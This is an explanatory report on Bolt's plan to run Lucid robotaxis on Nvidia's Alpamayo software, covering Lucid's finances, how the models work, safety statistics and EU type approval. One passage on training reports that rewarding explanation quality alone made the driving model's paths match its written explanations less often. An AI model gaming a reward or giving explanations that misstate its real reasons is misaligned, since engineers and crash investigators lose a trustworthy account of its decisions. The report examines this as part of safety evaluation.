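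Uber's employees will be the first to ride. The partners expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). They had originally planned to open a few months earlier, in 2026. Nuro's testing permit does not let it charge for rides, and California requires further permits for that.

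Uber's programme with Lucid and Nuro is the best evidence that Lucid can supply a working robotaxi, since Nuro would be unlikely to test the car without a driver if it distrusted the backup brakes and steering. Driverless tests began 16 months after the companies signed. At the same pace, Bolt's programme would begin them in January 2028. But Bolt may take longer, because it is waiting for a new car and has only just chosen its software, while Uber's partners started with a car that Lucid already built and software that Nuro had been developing for years.

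### Uber's deal and Bolt's compared

| | Uber | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | At least 35,000 | At least 25,000 |
| Commitment | "Purchase commitment" | Memorandum of understanding, no order |
| Money for Lucid | $500 million invested or promised | None disclosed |
| Vehicle | Gravity and Midsize | Midsize |
| Software | Nuro | Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack |
| Owner of the cars | Uber or its fleet partners | Bolt |
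| Region | Worldwide, starting in the Bay Area | Europe, with data collection first in Madrid |
| Stage in December 2026 | Driverless tests on public roads | Early development |
| First public rides | Planned for the first quarter of 2027 | No date |

The phrase "purchase commitment" comes from Argaam's *Lucid to receive new investments from PIF’s unit, Uber; plans share offering* (2026). Such a commitment is stronger than anything Bolt has signed, but it usually has conditions, and the buyer may be able to refuse cars that arrive late or fail its tests.

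Argaam also reported that Lucid will design Uber's vehicles exclusively for Uber's service. If Uber cut its order, Lucid might be unable to supply those cars to Bolt. Even if it could, it would have to replace Nuro's system with Nvidia's.

Uber competes with Bolt in much of Europe, has invested in Lucid, and has a firmer claim on Lucid's cars than Bolt does. Because Uber's robotaxi plans are worldwide, the two companies could one day use Lucid cars to compete for the same passengers in Madrid. Bolt has some protection if its contract fixes delivery dates and guarantees it a share of Midsize production. Such terms would be easier to get before placing an order than after.

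### Lucid Technologies and cars for private owners

Lucid has a practical reason to keep driver assistance and self-driving in one unit, Lucid Technologies. To brake automatically for a cyclist, a private car and a robotaxi both need cameras, a computer and a way to send commands to the brakes. If two departments designed these separately, Lucid could end up with two incompatible sets of wiring in one model.

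A separate unit might also make it easier to sell engineering work to other companies. Lucid has experience with this, having agreed in 2023 to sell electric motors and battery technology to Aston Martin.

Lucid also wants to sell Level 4 cars to private owners, a plan it announced with Nvidia in October 2025. MarketBeat (2025) described the joint programme as starting with "L2+" and eventually reaching Level 4. "L2+" is an industry term for advanced driver assistance that still requires the driver to watch the road.

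Private owners are harder to serve than robotaxi operators in some ways. Bolt can keep its cars in a few well-mapped districts and have staff clean and check the sensors every night. A private owner may want to drive from Madrid to a village in the mountains, and may not notice a cracked sensor cover for weeks. So a private car needs a steering wheel for the trips it can't make by itself, and it must not drive itself when a sensor is damaged.

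According to MarketBeat, Lucid hoped that the Nvidia programme would bring in recurring revenue from businesses and consumers. For example, owners might pay a monthly fee for self-driving. If 10,000 owners paid $100 a month, Lucid would receive $12 million a year, about 1% of its quarterly cash burn. The fees would become important only if Lucid sold far more cars than it does now.

Napoli's 2028 date for the first self-driving cars on the Midsize platform would also apply to private models. Those private models could help Bolt by spreading the cost of sensors and computers over more vehicles, but they would also compete with Bolt's project for Lucid's engineers.

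### Working with two driving systems

Lucid has to fit Nuro's system into Uber's cars and Nvidia's into Bolt's, which spreads some of the risk. Suppose each system has a 60% chance of being ready on time, independently of the other. There is then an 84% chance that at least one will be ready, but only a 36% chance that both will.

Bolt gets little of this protection. If Nvidia's software is late and Nuro's works, Lucid can keep selling to Uber while Bolt waits. Switching to Nuro would mean a new contract and new tests, and probably different sensors in different positions. A second software supplier also doesn't protect anyone from problems with the car. If the Midsize platform is late again, both Uber and Bolt will have to wait.

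The extra work arises whenever Lucid changes something in the car. Suppose a supplier updates the software in the Midsize car's brake controller so that the brakes respond slightly faster. Lucid first checks the update in the ordinary car. Nuro then has to confirm that its system still stops smoothly at a red light and still switches to the backup when the controller fails. Bolt and Nvidia have to run the same checks on their system. If the checks reveal a problem with either system, Lucid must change the update for everybody or maintain two versions of it.

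Still, supporting two robotaxi systems does not double Lucid's work. Both systems need the same backup brakes, steering and power supplies, which Lucid has to design only once, and Nuro's system also runs on Nvidia chips. Nuro and Nvidia do most of the software development. Lucid would also have to work with Nvidia on its private cars even without Bolt. Serving a second robotaxi customer probably makes sense if Lucid has enough engineers, but it may not have enough while it is cutting costs.

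### The latest results

Lucid (2026) published its third-quarter results on 9 November under a headline that included a 30% fall in cash use. The table compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, using figures from Lucid (2025). Liquidity is the money a company can access quickly, including loans it has arranged but not yet drawn.

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
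| Revenue | $337 million | $350 million |
| Cars built | 3,891 | 2,954 |
| Cars delivered | 4,078 | 3,806 |
| Liquidity at the end of the quarter | $4.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Liquidity including the loan increase announced with the results | $5.5 billion | $3.75 billion |

Arab News' *Lucid secures access to additional $1.75bn in PIF financing* (2026) reports that Lucid's revenue rose by 4% although the US market for battery-electric cars shrank by 41%. Revenue was still 12% below what analysts expected, according to 24/7 Wall St., partly because Lucid had cut production to match demand.

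Lucid spent $258 million more on building its cars than customers paid for them. This gross loss excludes most spending on research, sales and administration. Per car delivered, Lucid took in about $92,000 and spent about $160,000. These averages are rough, since some of the revenue comes from other sources. They also don't show what one more car would cost to build, since much of the cost is for a factory that is mostly idle.

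Lucid's loss attributable to ordinary shareholders was $2.74 per share under standard accounting rules, or very roughly $1.1 billion across about 400 million shares. Its debts and other obligations now exceed the book value of its assets by $2.1 billion.

Lucid spent $1.04 billion more cash than it took in during the quarter. That was 30% less than in the second quarter, which implies a burn of almost $1.5 billion then. Some of the improvement will be hard to repeat because it came from selling extra stock, which will run out. Lucid delivered about 850 more cars than it built, and at the average price those cars brought in nearly $80 million without Lucid having to build them that quarter.

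### The Public Investment Fund

Lucid relies on money from PIF, its largest shareholder and main lender, to keep operating. The loan from PIF's affiliate Ayar is a delayed-draw term loan, which means Ayar commits an amount in advance and Lucid draws it in portions when it needs cash. The loan is unsecured, so Lucid has not pledged a factory or other property that Ayar could seize if Lucid failed to repay.

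The loan has grown quickly. According to Lucid's filing on the original agreement, Ayar agreed to lend $750 million in August 2024. The limit rose to about $2 billion in November 2025. By late August 2026, Lucid had drawn $1.7 billion and had about $800 million left, which puts the limit at about $2.5 billion. The additional $1.75 billion announced in November brings it to about $4.25 billion.

Based on these figures, Lucid used roughly $5 billion in the 12 months after September 2025. It started with $4.2 billion of liquidity, its loan limit rose by about $1.75 billion, and the April deals were to bring in $1.05 billion, but only $2 billion was left at the end. Other borrowing and repayments could change the estimate somewhat, but it is close to what the quarterly burn figures imply.

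Lucid would find it difficult to replace PIF with ordinary investors. Its shares fell to $3.02 on 30 October, from near $20 a year earlier, and its market value was about $1.4 billion on 4 November. Issuing enough shares at that price to cover one quarter's cash burn would increase the number of shares by about 75%.

Whether Lucid survives to supply Bolt depends largely on whether PIF keeps funding it. There are good reasons to expect that it will. Lucid is building a car factory in Saudi Arabia, due to open in early 2027, and letting the company fail then would waste much of what the fund has spent. PIF or its affiliate provided or promised more money three times in the 13 months to November 2026. But each was a separate decision, and the fund could decide differently next time.

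### How long the money will last

Lucid says its liquidity will last into the fourth quarter of 2027, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. Arab News wrote "through the fourth quarter", which would be up to three months longer. For its liquidity to last until either date, Lucid has to spend less than it does now. The table shows when $3.75 billion would run out, counting from the end of September 2026.

| Cash burn per quarter | Money runs out |
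|---|---|
| $1.49 billion, as in the second quarter of 2026 | Mid-May 2027 |
| $1.04 billion, as in the third quarter | Late August 2027 |
| $0.94 billion (10% less than in the third quarter) | End of September 2027 |
| $0.75 billion (28% less) | End of December 2027 |

Lucid would need new money some months before these dates, because a carmaker can't run its accounts down to zero. Suppliers who fear that a customer will fail often ask to be paid in advance, which uses up the customer's cash faster.

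Lucid plans to improve its cash flow by $1.4 billion in 2026 and had achieved $800 million of this by November. Further savings would reduce its cash burn. The start of Midsize production will increase it at first, since Lucid has to buy parts and pay workers before customers pay for the cars. Later, the effect will depend on how many Midsize cars Lucid sells and whether it sells them for more than they cost to build.

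The money should be enough for Uber's launch in the first quarter of 2027, even at the second-quarter burn rate. It should also cover at least the start of data collection in Madrid, which needs only a few cars. The greater risk is to midsize production, which is due in the second half of 2027. At the current rate, Lucid could run out of money by the time the first cars leave the factory.

Bolt's cars come after that. If Lucid keeps burning cash at the same rate, it would need about $1.5 billion more to reach the start of 2028, the earliest year for its self-driving Midsize cars, or about $5.6 billion more to reach the end of that year. Sales to Bolt can't cover this shortfall. Even $1.25 billion for all 25,000 cars would be only slightly more than the cash Lucid burned between July and September. The money would arrive over several years, and most of it would be spent on building the cars.

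Bolt can reduce its risk before it orders. For example, it could require a store of spare parts in Europe and have Lucid deposit the car's software and technical drawings with a third party that would release them if Lucid failed. These measures would help Bolt keep the cars it had already received running, but another company would still have to build the rest.

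## The driving system and how it could be shown to be safe

Bolt had worked with Nvidia for seven months before choosing the Alpamayo Stack for its Lucid cars. *Bolt and Nvidia partner on AI foundation for scaling AVs in Europe* (Awan, 2026) reported in March that the companies would combine data from Bolt's ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets with Nvidia's AI models and simulation tools. Kabanov said that Europe would keep "full control over our data and technology".

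That description is generous, because the system's computers, driving software and safety tools all come from one American company. Bolt could still replace parts of it, since Hyperion also works with other companies' driving software. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Uber's planned robotaxis in Munich would combine Hyperion with software from Autobrains. Nvidia also publishes its Alpamayo models under a licence that allows commercial use, so Bolt could probably keep using a model it had adapted even if the partnership ended.

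### Hyperion, the Alpamayo Stack and Halos

Hyperion is the hardware design. Hyperion 10, the version that Nvidia presented in October 2025, has 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights. Radar measures distance and speed even in fog, and lidar measures the shape of objects with laser pulses. The ultrasonic sensors detect kerbs and posts very close to the car.

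Bolt's version has two Drive AGX Thor computers, according to Awan. Each can do up to 2,000 trillion simple calculations per second and has 64 GB of memory.

The driving software, the Alpamayo Stack, combines what Nvidia calls "reasoning AI" with classical perception and planning, as Lambert reported. The similarly named Alpamayo models, a family of AI models that anyone can download, supply the "reasoning AI", but a car needs much more software than that.

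Halos is Nvidia's safety system. One part, Halos OS, runs in the car and makes sure the driving programs get computing time when they need it. It builds on an operating system that has passed safety certification. The driving programs can still produce a wrong steering command, even when they run on time. Other parts of Halos, including the new Halos Safe, help engineers test the driving itself.

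### From camera images to a path

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 36 km/h along a narrow street in Madrid. A delivery van is double-parked ahead, and a cyclist 15 metres in front of the robotaxi is about to swing left around it. The published Alpamayo models would handle the scene roughly like this:

1. The cameras take a picture every tenth of a second. The model receives the last four pictures from each camera and a record of the car's own recent movement.
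2. An image encoder turns each picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers that describe parts of the picture. A picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
3. A language model that can process images uses the tokens to write a short explanation, such as "Slow down for the cyclist moving left around the stopped van". Nvidia calls this a Chain of Causation, because it links a driving decision to its causes.
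4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. One number in each pair is the car's acceleration and the other is how sharply it turns.
5. Equations of motion convert these numbers into a path.

If the cyclist is riding at 18 km/h, the car can brake at 2 m/s² for two and a half seconds to match that speed. It will then be almost nine metres behind the cyclist and can follow at that distance past the van. The cameras take new pictures a tenth of a second after the first ones, so if the cyclist has stopped instead, the next path can end in a stop too.

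The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which turns random numbers into a sensible path. Suppose the correct acceleration *a* at some moment is −2 m/s² and the random starting number *ε* is +1. The direction from the start to the goal is *a* − *ε*, or −3. During training, the network receives mixtures of the two numbers, (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, with *t* between 0 and 1. Halfway, the mixture is −0.5, and the network learns to predict the direction −3 from this mixture and the scene. In the car, it starts from a new random number and takes, say, ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted direction. From +1, for example, ten steps of −0.3 lead to −2.

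This method is much faster than having the language model write out the path one number at a time. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's main paper on the models, the action expert took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for the language model.

The action expert uses more than the written explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how each of the expert's layers also draws on the language model's internal results, which include information from the images. These results can supply details that a short explanation leaves out, such as some of the parked cars, but they also mean that the path can differ from what the explanation describes.

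### What classical planning is for

The published models take in camera video, text and data on the car's movement, but no lidar or radar data. Lidar and radar are therefore most useful to the classical part of the software. Classical perception combines their measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A classical planner then looks for a path that obeys rules written by engineers.

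In the Madrid scene, the AI model might propose passing the cyclist with a gap of 60 centimetres. If the engineers had set a minimum gap of 1.5 metres, the planner could reject that path and keep the car behind the cyclist. The largest published model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can also give a planner a brief instruction such as "yield" or "change lanes" and let the planner work out the path, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact page from August 2026.

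Rules alone would not be enough either, because a car that is never allowed to cross a solid line could wait behind the van until the driver finished the deliveries. The AI model is meant to identify that the van is unlikely to move and that going around it is reasonable.

The two parts protect the cyclist best if they fail in different conditions. If a low sun blinds the cameras, lidar may still detect the bicycle. But if both parts rely on the same camera, the second adds little protection when that camera is blinded.

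### How Nvidia trains the models

*Alpamayo-R1* describes three stages of training. Nvidia starts with Cosmos-Reason, a model it had already trained to answer questions about videos of the physical world.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate human drivers. It receives the images up to some moment and predicts where the driver went over the next six seconds or so. Nvidia used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Imitation works well in ordinary traffic but less well in rare situations, because even a large dataset has few examples of them.

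The second stage adds explanations, using 700,000 video segments that Nvidia prepared, each labelled with the driver's decision and its causes. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. The causes have to be visible in the two seconds before the decision. Otherwise, a labeller who had watched the whole video might write that the driver slowed down for a pedestrian who only appeared later.

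The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for the same scene, and the training makes the better ones more likely. Another AI model grades each explanation from 0 to 5, and a simple program checks whether the path matches the explanation. The score also depends on whether the path avoids collisions, is smooth and stays close to what the human driver did.

An experiment with a small model showed why the matching check is needed. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of paths that matched their explanation fell from 62% to 53%. With all the rewards, 83% of paths matched, and the rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 6.9% to 3.7%.

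About one path in six still failed the check, although some may have failed because the program couldn't interpret the explanation. Nvidia presents the written explanations as a way to inspect and audit driving decisions. They can help engineers find faults, but after a crash, investigators should not assume that the explanation gives the real cause.

### Results in simulation

The easiest test compares the model's path with what a human driver did in a recording. In difficult scenes, written reasoning reduced the average error over six seconds from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. But this measure uses the best of six predicted paths, while a car can follow only one. In another test, Nvidia measured only the most likely path of a small model, and the average error was about two metres.

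This kind of test also can't show what happens after a mistake. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next picture should look different, but the recording stays the same. Nvidia therefore built AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings and draws new pictures as the car moves. The paper reports results for 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each.

| | Path only | With written reasoning |
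|---|---:|---:|
| Scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Distance, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The reasoning model stayed on the road more often, but the difference in close encounters is too small to mean much, because 4% of 75 scenes is three and 3% is about two. The last row shows almost no improvement. Nvidia's fact page wrongly gives 35% as the reduction in close encounters. In the paper, close encounters fell by 25%, and the 35% reduction is for leaving the drivable area.

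The test amounts to at most 25 minutes of driving. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so a simulated cyclist would not brake if the car cut in, and a simulated driver behind would not slow down if the car stopped.

Nvidia has tested its newer models on 913 reconstructed scenes. The average distance between events was 0.73 km for Alpamayo 1, 1.37 km for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.50 km for Alpamayo 2 Super. The gain from Alpamayo 1.5 to Alpamayo 2 Super is small given that the newer model is more than three times as large, and the error margins of the two results overlap.

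An event every 1.5 km would be intolerable in a taxi, and the tests show that an Alpamayo model is not ready to drive a robotaxi by itself. But the figure doesn't predict how Bolt's cars will drive, because most of these events are not crashes and the tests cover the AI model without the classical software that would work alongside it.

### Results on the road

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that a test car drove through complex city traffic without human intervention. The paper describes one intersection, where the car stopped at a red light and turned when the light changed. It doesn't give the distance driven or the number of trips, so the test shows that the model can control a real car but not how often it fails.

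The paper's experiments mainly used two forward-facing cameras. With only those cameras, the car pulling out around the van in the Madrid scene could not see a motorcycle coming up behind it. Alpamayo 2 Super uses cameras on all sides.

The model in the paper took 99 milliseconds to plan a path from images, just under Nvidia's target of 100. Writing the explanation took 70 of those milliseconds, and a version without explanations took 29 in total. Nvidia measured these times on a powerful workstation chip, not on the Thor computer that will be in Bolt's cars.

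### A model small enough for the car

Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in the car. In a test with seven cameras, it used more than 70 GB of memory, and one Thor has 64 GB. Nvidia intends developers to run it on many driving scenes and train a smaller model to produce similar outputs.

In October Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model for use inside the car. It has 2 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, compared with 34 billion for Alpamayo 2 Super. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) reports that Nvidia designed it to run on Thor at 10 Hz, or ten outputs per second. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, presents larger models as the basis for developing models that fit in a car.

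At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so it covers 1.4 metres between two outputs. It can travel further than that before it reacts. Suppose a child steps out from behind the van just after the cameras have taken a picture. The child first appears in the next picture, a tenth of a second later. If the model then needs another tenth of a second to produce a path, the car will have travelled 2.8 metres before it can start to brake. A human driver who takes one second to react would travel 14 metres before braking.

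The software can therefore react quickly enough if it recognises the child. A smaller model may do this less reliably than the larger model it learned from. 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声* reports a 48.9% improvement for Alpamayo 2 Edge in simulations where the model controls the car. This is encouraging, but Bolt cannot tell from a percentage gain how often the model still makes dangerous mistakes.

### What the Madrid cars will do in 2027

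If regulators agree, the cars in Madrid will at first only record data, without carrying passengers. Potter reported that Germany will follow once this phase has succeeded.

Bolt already has a lot of data from its ride-hailing business, but a driver's phone mainly records where a car went and how fast. It doesn't capture what a roof camera would, such as a cyclist swinging around a van. The Lucid cars in Madrid can record camera images, lidar measurements and the driver's response together.

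Awan says Bolt will search such recordings with Nvidia's Cosmos models, rebuild the recorded streets for simulation and generate variations of them. Bolt will then use Alpamayo to adapt the driving to European habits. Software trained on wide American streets may, for instance, wait too long for a gap at a busy Madrid roundabout.

A person can drive the cars while the new software runs without controlling them. If the software would have overtaken a cyclist where the human driver waited, engineers can look at the recording and decide which was right. This lets them find mistakes without endangering anyone, but they can't see how the cyclist would have reacted to the software's choice.

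Even a small programme could produce a useful amount of data. If 20 cars each recorded for eight hours a day on 250 days, Bolt would have 40,000 hours after a year, half as much as Nvidia used for *Alpamayo-R1*. The content of the recordings matters as much as the total. In one of Nvidia's experiments, increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut the error by 13%, but a further increase to 2 million cut it by less than 1%. A hundred recordings of cyclists passing double-parked vans could add more than another thousand hours of quiet traffic on the same avenue, which would probably add little.

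### Why kilometres alone prove little

The 20 cars would drive about 800,000 km in that year at an average of 20 km/h. Fatal crashes are so rare that this distance is far too short to show that the software is safer than human drivers.

If a fleet has fatal crashes at a true rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance that it drives *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* is 3. So if a fleet drives 3/*r* kilometres without a fatal crash, its owner can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*.

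Germany, a useful European benchmark, has about 4 road deaths per billion kilometres driven (about 2,800 deaths a year over roughly 700 billion km). If each death came from a separate crash, a fleet would have to drive 750 million km (3 ÷ 0.000000004) without a fatal crash to show that it does better.

The table shows how long this would take if each robotaxi drove 80,000 km a year. It also covers crashes that injure someone. Germany has about 290,000 of these a year, or roughly 400 per billion kilometres.

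| | 100 cars | 25,000 cars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance per year | 8 million km | 2 billion km |
| Time needed with no fatal crash | 94 years | 4.5 months |
| Time needed with one fatal crash | 148 years | 7 months |
| Time needed with no injury crash | 11 months | 1.4 days |

Bolt therefore can't prove in advance, from driving data alone, that its fleet will kill fewer people than human drivers do. A hundred cars would take most of a century to drive the 750 million km needed. The full fleet would cover that distance within months, but only by exposing the public to the risk. If the software were exactly as dangerous as the average German driver, about three people would die in the process.

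A good fleet could also fail the test through bad luck. If Bolt's cars had half the human rate of fatal crashes, they would still have a 78% chance of at least one fatal crash in 750 million km. Bolt would then have to drive the cars further to pass the test.

Software updates make the problem worse, because kilometres driven with the old version are good evidence about the new one only if the update hasn't introduced a new fault. If Bolt changed the software every month, even 25,000 cars would drive only 167 million km with each version.

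Injury crashes provide enough data much sooner than deaths do, so they are more useful for assessing a small fleet. But a low rate of minor injuries doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. A robotaxi might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions at traffic lights and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

The comparison also has to be fair. The German figures include motorways, country roads and drunk drivers. A better benchmark would be sober taxi drivers on the same streets at the same hours, but they may have too few crashes for a reliable rate.

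### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers test the driving system on a rare, dangerous scene as often as they like. For example, they can take a Madrid recording of a cyclist passing a van and vary the cyclist's speed, the gap to the van, the light and the rain. Ten values for each give 10,000 versions of the scene. They could also make the van's door open just as the cyclist passes.

The number of runs has to be large. If a robotaxi meets a cyclist passing a double-parked van once every 20 km, the full fleet would do so 100 million times a year. Even if the cars hit the cyclist in one case in a million, there would be 100 such collisions a year.

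Engineers would need 3 million simulated runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million runs. At 20 seconds each, the runs would add up to almost two years of driving, but a thousand computers running in real time could finish them in 17 hours.

This calculation holds only if the simulated scenes resemble the real ones. If no simulated cyclist wobbles when a door opens, 3 million runs don't test how the car responds to one who does. Nvidia now offers AlpaGym, a training system in which the other road users react to the car. This is more realistic than replaying recordings, but the reactions come from a model of human behaviour, which may be wrong.

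Engineers also need to know how common each scene is. A failure in one run out of a thousand matters far more if the scene occurs every day than if it occurs once in ten years. The Madrid cars can help by recording how often they encounter cyclists, double-parked vans and open doors, but they will be less helpful for scenes so rare that 20 cars never encounter them.

### What Halos Safe adds

Halos Safe connects the results of simulation, laboratory tests of the real computer, road tests and fleet monitoring, all of which use shared scenarios and performance targets. Potter reports that regulators should get more than a pass or fail.

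One requirement might be that the car must not endanger a cyclist who is passing a stopped vehicle. Engineers first run thousands of versions of the scene in simulation. They then connect a real Thor computer to simulated sensors to check that it still produces a path in time when it is hot or under heavy load. Finally, they repeat a few versions on a closed track with a dummy cyclist. If the car brakes later on the track than in simulation, they need to correct the simulation, and the earlier results may no longer be valid.

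Monitoring continues once the cars carry passengers. If the cars often brake hard near delivery vans in one district, engineers can add those scenes to the tests and check the next update against them. A regulator who asks why Bolt considers the update safe can trace the evidence back to each test.

Nvidia developed the evaluation methods with TÜV Rheinland, an established German testing company, and the engineering firms dSPACE and IVEX. TÜV Rheinland's involvement is a good sign for the methods, but the company has not examined Bolt's cars, which don't exist yet. European authorities will apply their own tests before they approve a robotaxi.

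Halos Safe can show that the software passed every test on the list, but it can't show that the list includes every scenario that could kill someone. Independent experts could reduce the risk of a missing scenario by adding ones that neither Bolt nor Nvidia has seen.

With better tools, companies may also be tempted to do less road testing. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia expects a data system led by Porsche to replace up to 90% of repeated real-car tests. Skipping repeated tests is reasonable when the simulation has proved accurate for the same kind of scene. For a new city or a new arrangement of cameras, engineers first have to establish that accuracy on the road.

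### Driverless services and Waymo's record

No public robotaxi service appears to be running on Nvidia's own driving software without a human driver yet. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the first such services would start with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 markets by 2028. The August fact page lists the first production vehicles with small Alpamayo models as expected in late 2026 or early 2027, but doesn't describe them as driverless.

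Some companies already use Nvidia's chips in self-driving cars, including Nuro in its tests of Uber's Lucid robotaxis. Their results are evidence about the chips and their own software rather than about Alpamayo. Mercedes-Benz is closer to Bolt because it developed its MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO system with Nvidia and expects approval for use in German cities soon. But that system assists a driver, who has to watch the road and correct its mistakes.

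If the American launches go to plan, Bolt will be able to learn from them before its own cars are ready. If Uber ran 500 cars on Nvidia's software for a year, at 80,000 km each, they would cover 40 million km. That would be enough to learn a good deal about injury crashes but little about deaths. Bolt would still have to show that the software performs as well in Madrid and in a different car.

Waymo has much stronger evidence. Its published crash data up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles (about 204 million km) without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo made this comparison itself, but American companies must report such crashes to the national road-safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of the data.

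Even this distance was too short to prove much about deaths alone. The American rate is roughly 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres, so Waymo would have needed about 400 million km without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. Its cars had also been involved in fatal crashes that they did not cause. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

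Waymo's record shows that robotaxis can be much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it can't show that Bolt's will be, because Waymo uses its own software, sensors and maps, and did its driving over years in American cities. A Bolt fleet of 100 cars would need more than 25 years to drive as far as Waymo had by September 2025, while 1,000 cars would need about two and a half years.

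## European Union approval and the limit of 1,500 cars a year

The European Union requires type approval, an official finding that a vehicle design meets its rules, before anyone can sell or register cars of that design. In the United States, carmakers certify their own models as meeting federal safety standards. Bolt's robotaxis will need EU type approval, and the main route now open to driverless taxis is limited to 1,500 cars of each type a year.

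### How type approval works

The framework law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). Under it, a carmaker obtains approval for a new model in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one EU country and describes the design.
2. A testing organisation designated by the authority checks the brakes, steering, lights, crash protection and other systems. Computer simulation can replace some of the physical tests.
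3. The authority certifies the systems and then the whole vehicle.
4. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for every car it builds, which confirms that the car matches the approved type.
5. The owner uses this certificate to register the car in any EU country.

Lucid does most of the approval work only once per model. Each car built under that approval then needs only a certificate that it matches the design. A country can also approve a design under its national rules, but that approval is valid only in that country.

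The law makes one company, the "manufacturer", responsible for every aspect of the approval, even if other companies did much of the design and construction. Lucid could be the manufacturer of the whole robotaxi. Alternatively, the companies could use multi-stage approval, in which Lucid would get approval for the car without its automated driving system (ADS), and a second company, perhaps Bolt's self-driving unit, would install the ADS and get approval for the completed vehicle. That second company would be responsible to the approval authority for Nvidia's software. Lucid and Bolt have not said which arrangement they will use.

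### What driverless cars need in addition

No single measurement can show whether a car's software will brake for a cyclist, the way a brake test can show how quickly the car stops. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) therefore added requirements for the automated driving system (ADS) itself. They cover carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, driving between fixed points, and parking. Bolt's taxis would fall under the first use.

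The manufacturer must state the car's operational design domain, including the weather, light, types of road and, where relevant, the area. The car must recognise the limits of this domain, anticipate when it is about to cross one and stop in a safe place. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², a rate at which it would stop from 50 km/h in about 24 metres. An operator outside the car may confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes while the car is standing still, but may not drive it remotely.

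The tests use three groups of traffic scenarios. Nominal scenarios are everyday situations, such as following a cyclist past a parked van. Critical scenarios are rare and dangerous, such as a child stepping out from behind the van. In failure scenarios, a part such as the main brake controller breaks. The manufacturer can run many of these scenarios in simulation but has to show that the simulation is credible. The rules include a minimum set of test scenarios, according to the UK Government's *EM on EU Delegated Act updating Regulation 2019 2144 automated driving systems*, an explanatory memorandum for the British parliament.

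If a collision is unavoidable, the requirements bar the system from weighing people's lives by their personal characteristics, so it can't favour a child over a pensioner. The system also must not treat the lives of people outside the car as less important than those of its passengers.

The regulation requires the car to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a human-driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. For Bolt, the natural comparison would be with human taxi drivers on the same streets. But the manufacturer sets the detailed criteria for passing, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology. The authority can examine these criteria, but it doesn't start with a numerical threshold of its own.

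The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for finding and correcting dangers from the car's first design to its scrapping. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) requires a certificate for this system before it considers a Level 4 car, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. Since March 2026, the manufacturer has also needed arrangements that bring its suppliers and the companies deploying the cars into this system. If Lucid were the manufacturer, it would need such arrangements with Nvidia and Bolt.

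After approval, the manufacturer must report to the authority on the system's safety in use. The car must record collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and requests to the remote operator, along with the software version running at the time. Recording the version helps investigators find out whether a recent update introduced a fault.

A steering wheel can also change a robotaxi's legal category, because a car that a person can drive faster than 6 km/h counts as a "dual mode" vehicle. Such a vehicle may switch between the driver and the ADS only when standing still. If a car without a driving position broke down, Bolt's staff could still move it at walking pace with a remote control, from no more than 10 metres away. A robotaxi based on the Cosmos could easily keep its steering wheel, which would let staff drive it to a workshop.

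### A test that continues on the road

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University in Sweden, argues that this system never settles whether a driverless car is safe before the car reaches the public. Eriksson builds on the work of the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who argues that algorithms are hard to inspect because companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning makes them too complex for even experts to follow. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when a car interacts with an open environment. For example, a robotaxi that hesitates at a crossing might encourage a cyclist to go first, and the car's next move would then depend on what the cyclist does.

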